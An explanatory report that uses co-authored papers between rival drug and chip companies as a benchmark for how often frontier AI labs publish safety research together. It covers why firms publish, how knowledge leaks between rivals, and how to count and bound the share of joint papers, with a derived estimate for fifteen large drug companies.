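# Joint papers between rival drug and chip companies as a benchmark for AI labs

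## What are joint papers between rival firms, and why compare industries?

A joint paper, or co-publication, is a research paper whose authors list affiliations with at least two organisations. Companies often write them with universities. *Do firms publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) studied the companies that spend most on research worldwide and found academic co-authors on 58% of their papers from 2011 to 2015. In a joint paper between rivals, at least two of the organisations sell competing products. Competing drug companies have sometimes written papers together, and so have competing chip companies. More recently, a few such papers have come from frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These AI papers are about safety, meaning research on how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

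Joint papers between rival AI labs may be unusual, but we can only tell by comparing their rate with the rate in another industry. Suppose an AI lab shares authorship with rivals on one paper in a hundred. The lab would be unusually open if rival drug companies did so on one paper in a thousand, but unusually closed if they did so on one in ten.

The public debate already includes claims about what is normal among rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, likened this to aviation, where companies have long cooperated on safety, and said there had been many cases of companies trying to help one another, according to Fakty's *OpenAI, Anthropic та Google об’єднують зусилля задля безпеки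 ШІ* (2026). He was making a claim about how common such cooperation is, but he gave no rate. The three companies also want to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Rivals could run such a body for years without writing a paper together, so joint papers measure only part of their cooperation. But joint papers are public, dated and signed, so an outsider can count them.

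### Why a company publishes at all

Companies publish many papers, even though research costs money and competitors can read the results for free. According to ITIF's *Firms with the highest R&D spending* (2018), the 2,500 firms with the largest research budgets contributed to more than 300,000 papers from 2011 to 2015, roughly the academic output of France, and 84% of these firms published at least one paper.

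Hicks (1995) gives the classic explanation of why companies publish in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management*. Much of what a research group knows is tacit know-how that no paper fully records. A paper signals that the know-how exists, and it earns the company the technical reputation it needs to take part in what Hicks calls the "barter-governed exchange" of knowledge. A university chemist with an interesting unpublished result will talk more freely to an industrial chemist whose publication record shows they have something to offer in return. Rafols, Hopkins and colleagues (2012) apply the argument to drug discovery in *Big Pharma, little science?*, where publishing connects a company to academic knowledge, skilled recruits and informal advice, and sends a signal to investors.

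Later work has added to the list. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies and sorted the reasons into five groups: access to outside knowledge, recruitment, patent strategy, reputation and sales. The first two come up most, each in about a third of the studies. (This measures what scholars have written about, which need not match what moves companies.)

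Companies recruiting scientists can pay them less if the job lets them continue doing science. One study in the review looked at postdoctoral biologists finishing a job search and found that the more science-oriented employers paid less. Another found that companies that forbid publication are likely to pay scientists more to make up for it.

The patent motive for publishing is to stop anyone else from owning an idea. A patent office grants a patent only on something new, and a published result is no longer new. In 1994 Merck released data on human gene sequences into the public domain. If others had patented those genes, they could have blocked Merck's later work on heart disease and cholesterol drugs. Rotolo and colleagues note that researchers have tested this motive less than any other; much of the writing on it is conceptual or based on models.

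Drug companies also publish to persuade doctors and regulators. Doctors trust a good journal more than a brochure, and regulators want evidence. New drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004 averaged about 19 publications and 23 patents each. Rafols and colleagues say companies use papers on drugs in development as marketing tools, including to argue that their compound is better than a competitor's.

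Nearly all of this explains why a company would publish alone or with a university. Several of the reasons are weaker when the co-author is a rival. A university can give a company access to academic science without competing with it. And a company is unlikely to co-author a paper meant to show that a rival's drug beats its own.

Some reasons for publishing still apply when the co-author is a rival. Companies publish to spread technical standards, such as protocols for clinical trials, and a standard is presumably more persuasive with two competitors' names on it. Two rivals that both want a research tool to stay free of patents can publish it together. The review also describes a kind of reciprocity, in which one firm's openness encourages its competitors to be open, and firms that publish may punish those that only read by not publishing for a while. If these are the main reasons left,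 rivals should publish together mostly on pre-competitive research, which is work on shared methods, tools or standards that does not decide whose product wins. This is a prediction from the firms' motives, and the papers could prove it wrong.

### What a company risks by publishing with a rival

Writing a paper with a rival can reveal more than the published text does, because the two teams talk, exchange drafts and see how the other side works. Three terms from the economics of innovation help describe what can pass between the teams, and one episode from the chip industry illustrates all three.

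For about 30 years, chip makers used aluminium for the wiring inside chips. Copper conducts better but contaminates silicon, and IBM spent about 30 years learning to use it before announcing a working technology in 1997. In *Basic Research, Applied Research, and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, Lim (2000) used patents, papers and interviews with about two dozen of the people involved to reconstruct how other companies caught up.

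A knowledge flow occurs when one firm uses something another firm learned, with or without payment. For example, in July 1998 Motorola licensed its copper technology to AMD in exchange for AMD's flash memory processes, and neither firm paid the other any money.

A knowledge spillover is a knowledge flow for which the firm that produced the knowledge is not paid. Motorola's copper process used a method that IBM had developed, but neither Motorola nor AMD paid IBM under their deal. The deal was therefore both a trade between Motorola and AMD and a spillover from IBM. Since Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow wrote about the problem around 1960, economists have worried that firms will do too little research if competitors can use the results without paying.

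Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge, which it builds partly by doing research itself. The standard reference is *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), though the two had introduced the idea a year earlier. They argued that a firm needs people who can understand the knowledge that spills over from others in order to benefit from it. A company can also recruit such people from outside. Chartered Semiconductor, a Singapore chip manufacturer, paid for students at local universities to do research on copper wiring, and the students had to join the company when they finished. *The many faces of absorptive capacity* (Lim, 2009) separates the ability to absorb the general science of a field from the ability to absorb the know-how of a particular technology, since a company can be good at one and poor at the other.

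Aghion and Jaravel stress in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that absorptive capacity can make firms' research efforts complementary, because a competitor's research is worth more to a company that does research of its own. Spillovers can therefore encourage research as well as discourage it. But in a joint paper, a close rival is probably the co-author best equipped to exploit anything disclosed by accident, because it works on the same problems and already knows most of the answer.

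Information does leak between rivals that work together. IBM and Motorola designed a microprocessor together in the 1990s, under an agreement that did not cover manufacturing processes. Motorola's engineers still saw the design rules that IBM meant to use with copper, and worked out from them that IBM was making progress. An IBM source told Lim that Motorola knew more than anyone else about what IBM was doing. Information can also leave with staff. When IBM cut back its copper project in the early 1990s, at least three key staff left for other firms, one of them for Motorola, according to one interviewee. A joint paper involves less contact over a shorter time than designing a processor, so the leak should be smaller, though of the same kind.

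Lawyers have also warned that coordination between the large AI labs could count as restricting output under American competition law, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thinks the labs do not need one. Fakty reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects large technology companies may use safety arguments to keep new competitors out. These objections concern agreements about pace and standards. A paper that reports an experiment does not restrict anyone's output, so writing one probably carries little legal risk, although a cautious legal department could still slow it down.

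### Who counts as a rival

Some joint papers are written by a company and its supplier or customer rather than by rivals. Intel and Applied Materials worked together on a way of etching copper, but Applied Materials is a supplier that makes the machines chip companies buy. Sun Microsystems was a customer of Texas Instruments, which manufactured Sun's processors. Papers from such pairs may contain a good deal of knowledge, but the companies are not rivals because neither loses a sale when the other does well.

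Small biotechnology companies are hard to classify as partners or rivals of large drug companies. Many of them discover a compound and hand it to a large company to test and sell, which makes them contractors or partners. Large companies have come to rely more on outside partners of all kinds. Rafols and colleagues found external collaborators on 62% of the large companies' papers in 1998 and 72% in 2009. But a biotechnology company that sells its own drug in competition with the large company's drug is a rival, and a reader cannot tell partners from rivals by the names on a paper alone.

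In principle, a paper by a parent company and its subsidiary counts as the work of one firm. This applies to papers by Roche and Genentech, by Johnson & Johnson and Janssen, or by Google DeepMind and another part of Google. Mergers are harder to handle. Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham competed until they merged in 2000, and Rafols and colleagues credit the earlier papers of both to the merged company. This suits their purpose of following research output over time, but it makes any paper the two wrote together as rivals in 1998 look like the work of a single firm.

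### Why drugs and chips

The drug industry is a useful comparison for frontier AI because both industries spend heavily on research, publish a lot, and are dominated by a few large companies. The 15 largest American and European drug companies spent about £46 billion a year on research between 2004 and 2007, roughly three times the budget of the US National Institutes of Health. They published about 10,000 papers a year, or about 4% of all papers in their fields. Rafols and colleagues credit them with more than half of the drugs brought to market since 1950.

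The chip industry is similar. It shipped $144 billion of products in 1999, and Lim's table of the race to copper lists only thirteen companies. Knowledge spills over easily in both industries.

The drug and chip industries also differ from each other, which is a reason to use both. In drugs, the companies that did more basic research also produced more innovations. In chips, IBM and AT&T did most of the basic research while many other firms innovated. Scientists at Merck and DuPont who published a larger share of their papers in basic science journals obtained more patents, while those who did so at IBM, AT&T and Intel obtained fewer. If rivals in two industries this different share papers at similar rates, that rate would be a fairly reliable benchmark. If the rates are far apart, the normal range is wide and it will be harder to tell whether the AI labs' rate is unusual.

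Neither industry is a close match for AI, and patents are probably the largest difference. A drug company normally holds the patent on a compound before it starts clinical trials, so it can publish the results without much fear of imitation. An AI lab has no equivalent protection for a trained model and relies mostly on secrecy. This should make AI labs more reluctant to publish with rivals, at least about how they build their models.

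Regulation has the same effect. A drug company needs evidence of safety to sell its product. No American agency approves AI models this way, so for now labs publish safety research largely by choice. But InfoCom describes one bill in Congress that would make labs submit new models to independent evaluators and another, still in draft, that would let the commerce secretary test models before release.

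The effect of product cycles is harder to predict. A drug takes around a decade to develop and then sells for years, whereas AI labs replace their leading models within months. A disclosed result may therefore become outdated sooner in AI, so a lab loses less by sharing it. But when a lab's lead lasts only months, giving away a few weeks of it is a significant loss.

Where an industry publishes affects how completely its papers are counted. Drug research appears mainly in journals, which the big bibliographic databases cover well. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and Rotolo and colleagues note that the database Scopus covers conference papers more broadly than its competitor, Web of Science. AI labs also post papers on preprint servers and their own websites, which both databases may miss. The same search for papers from Pfizer and Anthropic would therefore miss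 far more of Anthropic's.

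## How is a rate of joint papers between rivals measured?

The simplest measure of how often rivals publish together is the rival joint-paper share. It is the number of papers with authors from at least two rival firms, divided by the number of distinct papers from the whole group of firms. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which firms belong in the group and which papers are theirs.

### From a list of firms to a count

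The count starts with a list of firms. *Research Networks of Pharmaceutical Firms* (Calero, van Leeuwen and Tijssen, 2005) included any company that had a business unit under the standard industry code for drugs and at least five papers from 1996 to 2001. An industry code is easy to apply but too broad for finding rivals, because it groups companies that don't compete for sales, such as a vaccine maker and a maker of sleeping pills. A list made by hand from competing products fits the definition better, although two analysts might make different lists. Either way, the analyst should settle the list before looking at the papers, because someone who knows of a joint paper may want to add the firms that wrote it.

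The next step is to assign subsidiaries to their parent companies. Calero and colleagues gave every foreign branch the name of its parent and kept the country as a separate label, so they could tell Bayer's German laboratories from its American ones. They wanted to study cooperation within companies as well as between them, and they found 35 companies whose branches had published together across borders. A count of joint papers between rivals has to leave such papers out, because the branches belong to the same company.

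Matching names is slow, and people make mistakes. Schlager, Bornmann and Schweiger (2025) reduced the raw Austrian addresses in the Scopus database to 1,647 organisations in *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research*. Two researchers each did all the matching separately, then settled their differences. A quicker check is to count twice, once with a loose matching rule and once with a strict one. Newman did this with people's names in *Who is the best connected scientist?*. In MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, he found 1.09 million authors when he matched on surname and first initial, which merges some different people, and 1.52 million when he matched on all initials, which splits some people in two. The true number lies between them. The same approach would work for "Merck", a name that two unrelated drug companies use.

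The analyst then searches a database for papers by authors at each firm, pools the results and removes duplicates. Some work appears both as a preprint and as a journal article, and only one version should stay. A paper by Pfizer and Merck will also come up twice, once in each firm's search, so the analyst keeps one copy and records both firms on it. Finally, the analyst counts the papers with authors at two or more of the listed firms.

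It would be much less work to take an existing figure for papers with a company partner. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, a preprint from September 2026, searched Scopus for papers by 5,652 medical-device companies. Of the 72,560 papers on AI, 34.9% listed at least one other company. But Shermatov and colleagues classified partners by type of organisation, such as university, hospital or company, and paid no attention to what the companies sell. The other company on a paper about reading heart scans might be a rival scanner maker, but it might also be a software supplier, a drug company or a contractor. The rival share among these firms could be anywhere from almost nothing up to about a third. (It could even be slightly above 34.9%, because they acknowledge that some company research centres may have ended up in the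 wrong category.)

Classifying organizations by type can also hide companies. Schlager and colleagues count companies that only do research as research institutes, so a search for "companies" could miss a small biotechnology firm.

### The share and full counting

Write $J$ for the number of joint papers between rivals and $D$ for the number of distinct papers from the group. Then

$$\text{rival joint-paper share} = \frac{J}{D}$$

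In an invented example, firm A has 100 papers, firm B has 50, and 10 of these papers have authors from both firms. The two firms have 140 distinct papers between them, so the share of joint papers is 10/140, or 7.1%.

Published tables often give only a total for each firm. These totals usually rest on full counting, which credits a joint paper once to every organisation on it. A's and B's totals add up to 150, which is ten more than the number of distinct papers, because the ten joint papers appear in both totals. More generally, a paper with $k$ firms from the group adds $k$ to the firm totals but only 1 to the number of distinct papers. If $n_i$ is the total for firm $i$ and $k_p$ is the number of firms on paper $p$, then

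$$\sum_i n_i - D = \sum_p (k_p - 1)$$

Adding up the firms' paper totals and subtracting the number of distinct papers gives an upper bound on the number of joint papers. A paper from a single firm adds nothing to this difference, and a joint paper adds one for each firm beyond the first, so the difference equals the number of joint papers when no paper has more than two firms. Suppose three firms have totals that add up to 180, and 168 distinct papers. The difference is 12, which could come from 12 papers by two firms each, 6 papers by all three, or a mixture. This method is useful with older studies because an analyst can bound the number of joint papers without seeing any of them, provided the totals and the distinct count come from the same database and the same years.

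### The expected count

A share of 7.1% could be high or low depending on how much the two firms publish, because firms that publish more have more chances to appear on a paper together. Schlager and colleagues similarly found that the more two organisations published, the more likely they were to have a researcher working for both.

The expected count corrects for size. It is the number of joint papers that firms $i$ and $j$ would have if their names fell on the field's papers independently of each other:

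$$E_{ij} = \frac{n_i \times n_j}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of papers in the field, including those by universities and by firms outside the group. In the invented field, A's name is on 100 of 1,000 papers, or 10%. If the two firms' names appeared on papers independently, we would expect A's name on 10% of B's 50 papers, or 5. The two firms have 10 joint papers, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 2.

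The ratio also shows a problem with the share. Suppose a firm C with 50 papers joins the group, and then a firm D with 50. Suppose also that every pair of firms has exactly twice its expected count, as A and B do, and that no paper has more than two firms.

| Firms in the group | Pairs | Joint papers | Distinct papers | Share | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1 | 10 | 140 | 7.1% | 2 |
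| A, B, C | 3 | 25 | 175 | 14.3% | 2 |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 45 | 205 | 22.0% | 2 |

The share has tripled although no pair of firms is any more willing to work together. It rises because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of firms. A group of $F$ firms contains $F(F-1)/2$ pairs. If each firm has the same small fraction $s$ of the field's papers and the firms meet only by chance, the share is roughly

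$$\frac{(F-1)\,s}{2}$$

If each firm had 1% of the field, the share would be about 1% for a group of three firms and about 7% for a group of fifteen. Comparing three AI labs with fifteen drug companies on the share alone would therefore probably make the labs look closed, however they behaved. A fair comparison would use either groups of similar size or the ratio. A group's ratio is the total observed count for all pairs divided by the total expected count. For the four firms above, that is 45 divided by 22.5, or 2.

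### What counts as the field

The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on how somebody chooses $N$. Suppose A's 100 papers, B's 50 and the 10 joint papers stay the same, and only the boundary of the field changes. If the field has 10,000 papers, the expected count drops to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 20, which looks like a close partnership. If it has 500 papers, the expected count is 10 and the ratio is 1, which looks like pure chance.

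A broad field includes many papers on subjects that neither firm works on. Two companies that both study breast cancer will publish together more often than chance predicts across all of medicine, because they work on the same disease. A ratio above 1 in a broad field is therefore weak evidence that rivals seek each other out. A narrower field removes some of this effect, but an analyst can make the field so narrow that the ratio falls below 1.

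I don't know of a correct value for $N$, and there may not be one. The ratio is safer for comparing pairs within one field than for judging a single pair against 1. When comparing industries, the analyst should draw the field's boundary by the same rule each time and check whether the ranking stays the same with a wider and a narrower field.

Statisticians can also estimate the expected count from data. In the basic model that Schlager and colleagues describe, the expected number of links between two organisations depends on the product of their outputs, raised to some power, and on the travel time between them. The formula $n_i n_j / N$ is the special case in which the power is 1 and distance makes no difference. They found fewer shared researchers between organisations that were further apart, so two firms in the same city may have a high ratio partly because they are close together.

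### Small counts

Joint papers between rivals can be so few that one more or one fewer changes the rate a great deal. The usual way to express this is with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is $\mu$, the probability of seeing exactly $x$ events is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^x}{x!}$$

An analyst can work backwards from an observed count to the averages that could plausibly have produced it. The 95% range excludes averages so low that they give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and averages so high that they give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

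| Joint papers observed | 95% range for the average |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Three joint papers among 300 distinct papers are a share of 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 2.9%. A and B's ten joint papers are weaker evidence than they looked, because dividing the range for 10 by the expected count of 5 gives a ratio between 0.96 and 3.7, which just includes 1. A count of zero means little when the expected count is small, since a pair that should average two joint papers would have none about one time in seven.

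A rate of joint papers needs a range when it is used to compare how inclined two sets of firms are to publish together, even if the analyst has found every paper. Firms with the same inclination would not produce exactly the same number of papers every time. If the question is only how many papers the firms wrote, no range is needed, because a complete count has no sampling error.

The Poisson range is probably too narrow, because joint papers are not independent. Two firms that set up a joint project may publish three papers from it and then none for years. Schlager and colleagues dropped the plain Poisson model for their data because the counts varied more and included more zeros than it allows.

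### What distorts the count

Mergers can remove joint papers between rivals from the count, as with Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham. When a company changed hands between 1996 and 2002, Calero and colleagues renamed it after its eventual owner, even on papers from before the sale. They report an especially strong link between GlaxoSmithKline's British and American laboratories, which would include any papers the two companies wrote together while they were still rivals. Keeping the old names after a merger causes the opposite error, because papers by new colleagues then look like papers by rivals. Matching each paper's date to a list of who owned what in each year avoids both errors.

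A paper can be counted as joint just because one of its authors lists two affiliations. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million articles and found that almost one in three of those published in 2019 had an author with more than one affiliation. Their example has nine researchers who publish one article each: four at a university, two at a research institute and three at a college. If two of the university's researchers also list the institute, the institute's total rises from two to four and passes the college's, although nobody has done any more research. The three totals add up to 11 for nine articles, so the full-counting formula would report two joint papers.

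Katz and Martin discussed authors who list two addresses in *What is research collaboration?* (1997), a standard work on the subject. Schlager and colleagues quote them as saying one could argue that a paper by a single such author involves no collaboration at all. Katz and Martin added that such a paper often reflects an agreement between two institutions to share a researcher, which is a kind of cooperation.

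Papers by a single author who works for two rival firms probably inflate the count of joint papers only slightly. Schlager and colleagues found that few researchers in Austria work for two companies at once, and suggest that contracts and confidentiality rules prevent it. An analyst can also exclude these papers by counting a paper as joint only if it has a different author from each firm.

Job changes are likely to cause more trouble. Suppose five researchers at one AI lab finish an experiment and one of them leaves for a rival before the paper comes out. If she lists the rival as her affiliation, the paper looks like a joint paper between rivals, though the second lab contributed nothing. Moves like this may be common in AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers. Most researchers whose affiliations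 differed between papers had changed jobs in mid-career.

To exclude brief overlaps between jobs, Schlager and colleagues kept a pair of affiliations only if the same author listed both again at least two years later. This cut their links from 44,298 to 29,881. The filter suits a study of lasting appointments, but it would remove too many joint papers between rivals, since two firms may well have cooperated only once. With so few papers, it is better to check each by hand. Authors often say in a footnote where they did the work, and their earlier papers show where they were employed.

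Long author lists distort the counts for pairs of firms. According to the Web of Science Group (2020), the number of papers with over 50 authors more than doubled between 1998 and 2011, from about 400 to over 1,000, and one physics paper from 2015 has 5,153 authors at more than 500 addresses. A statement signed by staff from ten rival firms counts as one joint paper, so it barely affects the share of joint papers. But it adds 45 to the count of firm pairs and 9 to the difference between the sum of the firms' totals and the number of distinct papers.

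Newman proposed a weighting for this problem in his study of individual scientists. On a paper with $n$ authors, each pair of authors gets a tie of strength

$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

as if each scientist divided their time equally among the co-authors. Two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors in total, have a tie of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. *What holds AI safety together?* uses $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ and calls it Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula has no square root. The difference is large for long lists. On a paper with 101 authors, each pair gets 0.01 under Newman's formula and 0.1 under the other.

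The same idea works for firms if $n$ is the number of firms on the paper. Each pair on the ten-firm statement then gets 1/9, and the 45 pairs add up to 5 instead of 45. That total is still five times the weight of a two-firm paper, so it makes sense to calculate the ratio with and without the papers with the most firms.

The number of authors from each firm matters too. *What holds AI safety together?* measures the link between two institutions as the logarithm of one plus the product of their author counts. Ten authors split evenly give a link of 3.3, while a nine-to-one split gives 2.3. This seems sensible for rivals, since a paper with only one author from the other firm may just reflect a job change.

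### Joint papers and actual cooperation

Even a perfect count of joint papers would be only a partial indicator of cooperation. Katz and Martin warned of this limit, and Calero and colleagues repeat the warning for drug companies. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about their collaborations and found that about half left no trace in formal publications and about a third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

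Joint papers are also an imperfect guide to collaboration between companies and universities. Lundberg, Tomson and Lundkvist (2006), in *Collaboration uncovered*, compared a medical university's joint papers with its records of industrial funding. A third of the companies that had funded the university had no joint paper with it. Funding records were no better, since they included only 16% of the companies that had co-authored papers with the university.

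Counting joint papers can also overstate collaboration. Ponomariov and Boardman point out in *What is co-authorship?* that people become authors for many reasons besides collaboration, and that science policy researchers know this but use co-authorship anyway because the data are easy to get.

None of these studies looked at rival firms. Rivals have more reason than most to keep their cooperation quiet, so counting joint papers may well miss more than half of it. When comparing industries, the size of the missing share matters less than whether it is the same in each. If drug companies and AI labs each published half of their joint work, the ratio between their rates would still be right. But if drug companies published most of their joint work while AI labs mostly shared results in private, the labs would have a lower rate even if they cooperated just as much.

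## How often did rival drug companies publish together?

Between 1995 and 2009, at most about 3% of the papers from the 15 largest American and European drug companies had authors from two or more of those companies. Nobody seems to have published this share. The figure here comes from adding up company totals from Rafols and colleagues, who were studying whether large drug companies were doing less of their own research.

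Rafols and colleagues searched Web of Science for papers by 15 drug companies, eight European and seven American. They looked up subsidiaries, mergers and acquisitions in annual reports and a commercial database, and included the papers of any company that one of the 15 had bought. They kept articles, letters, notes, reviews and conference papers, which came to 160,841 records. The totals for each company ranged from 3,036 for Boehringer Ingelheim to 23,290 for Pfizer.

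### Most partners were not rivals

The share of the companies' papers with an outside partner rose from 62.1% in 1998 to 71.7% in 2009, and much of that rise was part of a general trend. Rafols and colleagues estimate that in the same fields, the share of papers by more than one organisation rose from 55.0% to 66.4% over that period, so the companies' lead narrowed slightly.

(An early summary of the same project gave a very different picture. Rafols, O'Hare and colleagues (2011), in *Publication trends in large pharmaceutical firms*, put the increase in the share of papers with outside partners at about 60% in Europe and the United States. The yearly figures in the full study imply an increase of about 15%.)

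Few of these partners can have been rivals. According to Rafols and colleagues, both the American and the European companies had partners from across the Atlantic on about 40% of their papers, and the vast majority of these partners were public research organisations. The companies also led less of the shared work over time. Their scientists were first authors on 43% of the papers with outside partners in 1998 and 35% in 2009. Rafols and colleagues interpret this as a sign of outsourcing, in which companies closed laboratories and relied on universities and small firms instead. Outsourcing adds partners to a company's papers even if the company never works with a competitor, so the rise to 71.7% is not evidence that rivals published together more often.

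### Deriving the rival share

Rafols and colleagues used full counting, which counts a paper once for each company on it, so the number of joint papers is at most the sum of the company totals minus the number of distinct papers. They also give separate totals for the European and American companies. The sums and differences below follow from the study's figures but do not appear in it.

| Companies | Sum of company totals | Distinct papers | Difference | Difference as share of distinct papers |
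| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 European | 86,287 | 84,863 | 1,424 | 1.7% |
| 7 American | 79,669 | 78,194 | 1,475 | 1.9% |
| All 15 | 165,956 | 160,841 | 5,115 | 3.2% |

There were therefore at most 5,115 joint papers, or 3.2% of the total, and fewer if some papers had three or more of the companies on them.

An addition mistake is unlikely to explain this gap, because the employee numbers for each company in the same table add up exactly to the European and American totals. Only the paper totals are lower than the sum of the companies' counts, as we would expect if Rafols and colleagues counted each paper once in the totals.

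The European and American totals also give a lower limit for the rival joint-paper share. They add up to 163,057, which is 2,216 more than the number of records. A paper with both European and American companies is counted once in each total, however many companies it has. So 2,216 papers had companies from both regions, and the share was at least 1.4%.

The true figure is probably closer to 3.2%. It could be as low as 1.4% only if every joint paper had both an American and a European company on it, which is hard to believe. The average joint paper would also need to have 3.3 of the companies on it. With an average of 2.2 companies the share would be 2.7%, and with an average of 2.5 it would be 2.1%. Some papers probably had several of the companies, because Rafols and colleagues found that very large collaborations, with more than 20 organisations and 40 authors, at least doubled over the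 period.

The companies wrote between about 150 and 340 joint papers a year, out of roughly 10,700. Counts this large are unlikely to be affected much by chance. The range is wide because the totals can't be used to work out how many companies were on each paper.

The share looks higher for a single company, because a joint paper appears on both companies' lists. On average, weighting companies by their number of papers, between 4.4% and 6.2% of a company's papers had a co-author from one of the other 14. This higher range is the better comparison for one AI lab's publication list, since the 3.2% applies only to a whole group of firms.

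### Which rivals published together

The 15 companies form 105 pairs. If every joint paper involved exactly two of them, the average pair published 49 papers together in 15 years, or a little over three a year.

Companies from the same continent seem to have published together more. On the same assumption, American pairs averaged 70 joint papers, European pairs 51 and transatlantic pairs 40. Size does not explain the gap between American and transatlantic pairs, because their expected counts are almost the same on average.

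Large joint projects might explain part of it, though. If four European and four American companies sign one paper, it adds three to the European difference and three to the American, but only one to the transatlantic. A few hundred such papers could make companies' preference for publishing with rivals from their own continent look much stronger than it was.

A company's headquarters are also a poor guide to where its scientists work. The European companies produced about 35% of their papers with laboratories in the United States. Roche produced 51% of its papers there, including those of Genentech, which it bought, and 24% in Switzerland. A paper by Roche and Merck may therefore come from two American laboratories.

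### How reliable the 3.2% is

The upper limit of 3.2% holds only if the 160,841 records contain no duplicates. Duplicates would mean fewer distinct papers and a higher limit. If just 1% of the records were duplicates, the limit would rise to 4.2%.

Rafols and colleagues must have removed most of the duplicates, because otherwise the number of records would equal the sum of the company totals. But they wrote in the 2011 summary that the search had yielded 160,841 records "which were cleaned", so that figure may be the count before cleaning. If cleaning removed any records, there would again be fewer distinct papers and the limit would be higher.

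In a note to a table showing where the companies did their research, Rafols and colleagues estimate that collaboration between the European companies causes 2.5% double counting. Their own totals imply about 1.7%. Part of the gap might come from papers by two laboratories of the same company. In the table, 51.5% of the European companies' papers came from their home countries and 14.0% from elsewhere in Europe. These add up to 65.5%, but the figure for Europe as a whole is 63.3%, so some papers were counted in both groups. They include papers that, for example, Novartis's Swiss and British laboratories wrote together, which are not joint papers between companies.

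This explanation is a guess, and the 2.5% may be right. If it is, and the other differences are too small by the same factor, the upper limit for all 15 companies would be about 4.7%, which is still a few papers in a hundred.

Mergers, by contrast, lower the count, because Rafols and colleagues credited an acquired company's earlier papers to its eventual owner. The count therefore misses any papers that Pfizer wrote with Warner-Lambert, Searle or Upjohn while they were competitors. If the same rule applied to Merck and Schering-Plough, which merged in 2009, the last year of the study, the count also misses any papers they wrote together in the preceding 14 years. The real number of joint papers between companies that were competing at the time was higher than the totals suggest, but working out how much higher would require going back to the papers.

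Treating all 15 companies as rivals probably has the opposite effect, because the 3.2% includes any paper that a specialist such as Novo Nordisk shared with a company that sells no competing products. Rafols and colleagues mapped the companies' papers by scientific field and found quite similar profiles. A more detailed map of 191 journals showed some specialities, such as mental illness at Eli Lilly and hormone disorders at Novo Nordisk, but it still did not clearly distinguish the largest companies. Pfizer, Novartis and Merck therefore look like rivals across much of their research.

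Rafols and colleagues warn that industrial scientists sometimes use ghost writing, publishing their work under the names of academics, who seem more disinterested to doctors and investors. If two companies ran a study together and only academics signed the paper, it would be missing from the count.

Tijssen's *Is the commercialisation of scientific research affecting the production of public knowledge?* (2004) tracked company papers worldwide. Rafols and colleagues report that its figures for 1996 to 2001 pointed to a decline in some types of collaboration. Tijssen argued that companies might be doing as much research as before but publishing less of it. Rafols and colleagues suggest that one reason may be fear of leaks before a company has a patent, which should discourage papers with rivals more than papers with universities. The number of joint papers could therefore fall even if companies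 cooperated as much as ever.

### Papers within one multinational

A count that treats each laboratory as a separate organisation can greatly overstate how often rivals publish together. The study by Calero and colleagues, for example, treats a company's branches in different countries as separate units.

The study started from a database of some 250,000 papers from 1996 to 2001 with at least one author at a company. The database covered about 40,000 organisations in all fields and countries. The study kept only papers that listed at least two drug company units, which left 378 units. Of these, 42% were in North America, 37% in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union, and 18% in Pacific Asia, mainly Japan and Taiwan.

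Under this rule, a paper by Bayer's German and American laboratories qualifies just as a paper by Bayer and Pfizer would, so two units that published together are not necessarily competitors. A company with laboratories in five countries contains ten pairs of units. The 35 multinationals whose branches published with one another accounted for 149 of the 378 units, or about four countries each.

One of the study's main findings is that the strongest links were between North America and the European Union. Calero and colleagues caution that this is harder to interpret because the links include those within companies as well as those between them. A German laboratory's American partner could be a competitor or a branch of the same company.

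Calero and colleagues sorted the 35 multinationals into three types of network. In the 19 centralised networks, including Bayer's, headquarters and foreign branches published with each other and with other companies. In the 13 decentralised networks, such as GlaxoSmithKline's, the branches had weak or no links with headquarters, and each published with other companies independently. GlaxoSmithKline's laboratories in Spain and France worked mainly with companies in their own region. In the remaining three, called gateway networks, only headquarters published with other companies. Baxter's German and Belgian branches published only with its American headquarters, which had partners elsewhere in North America and in Europe.

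If an analyst removes a company's internal links, how much of its apparent cooperation disappears depends on the type of company. Baxter's foreign branches would drop out entirely, because they had no outside partners among the drug companies. A decentralised company would keep most of its links.

Calero and colleagues chose companies by industry code, so removing the internal links still would not leave a count of links between rivals. They also analysed only papers with at least two units, so there is no suitable denominator for calculating how often rivals published together.

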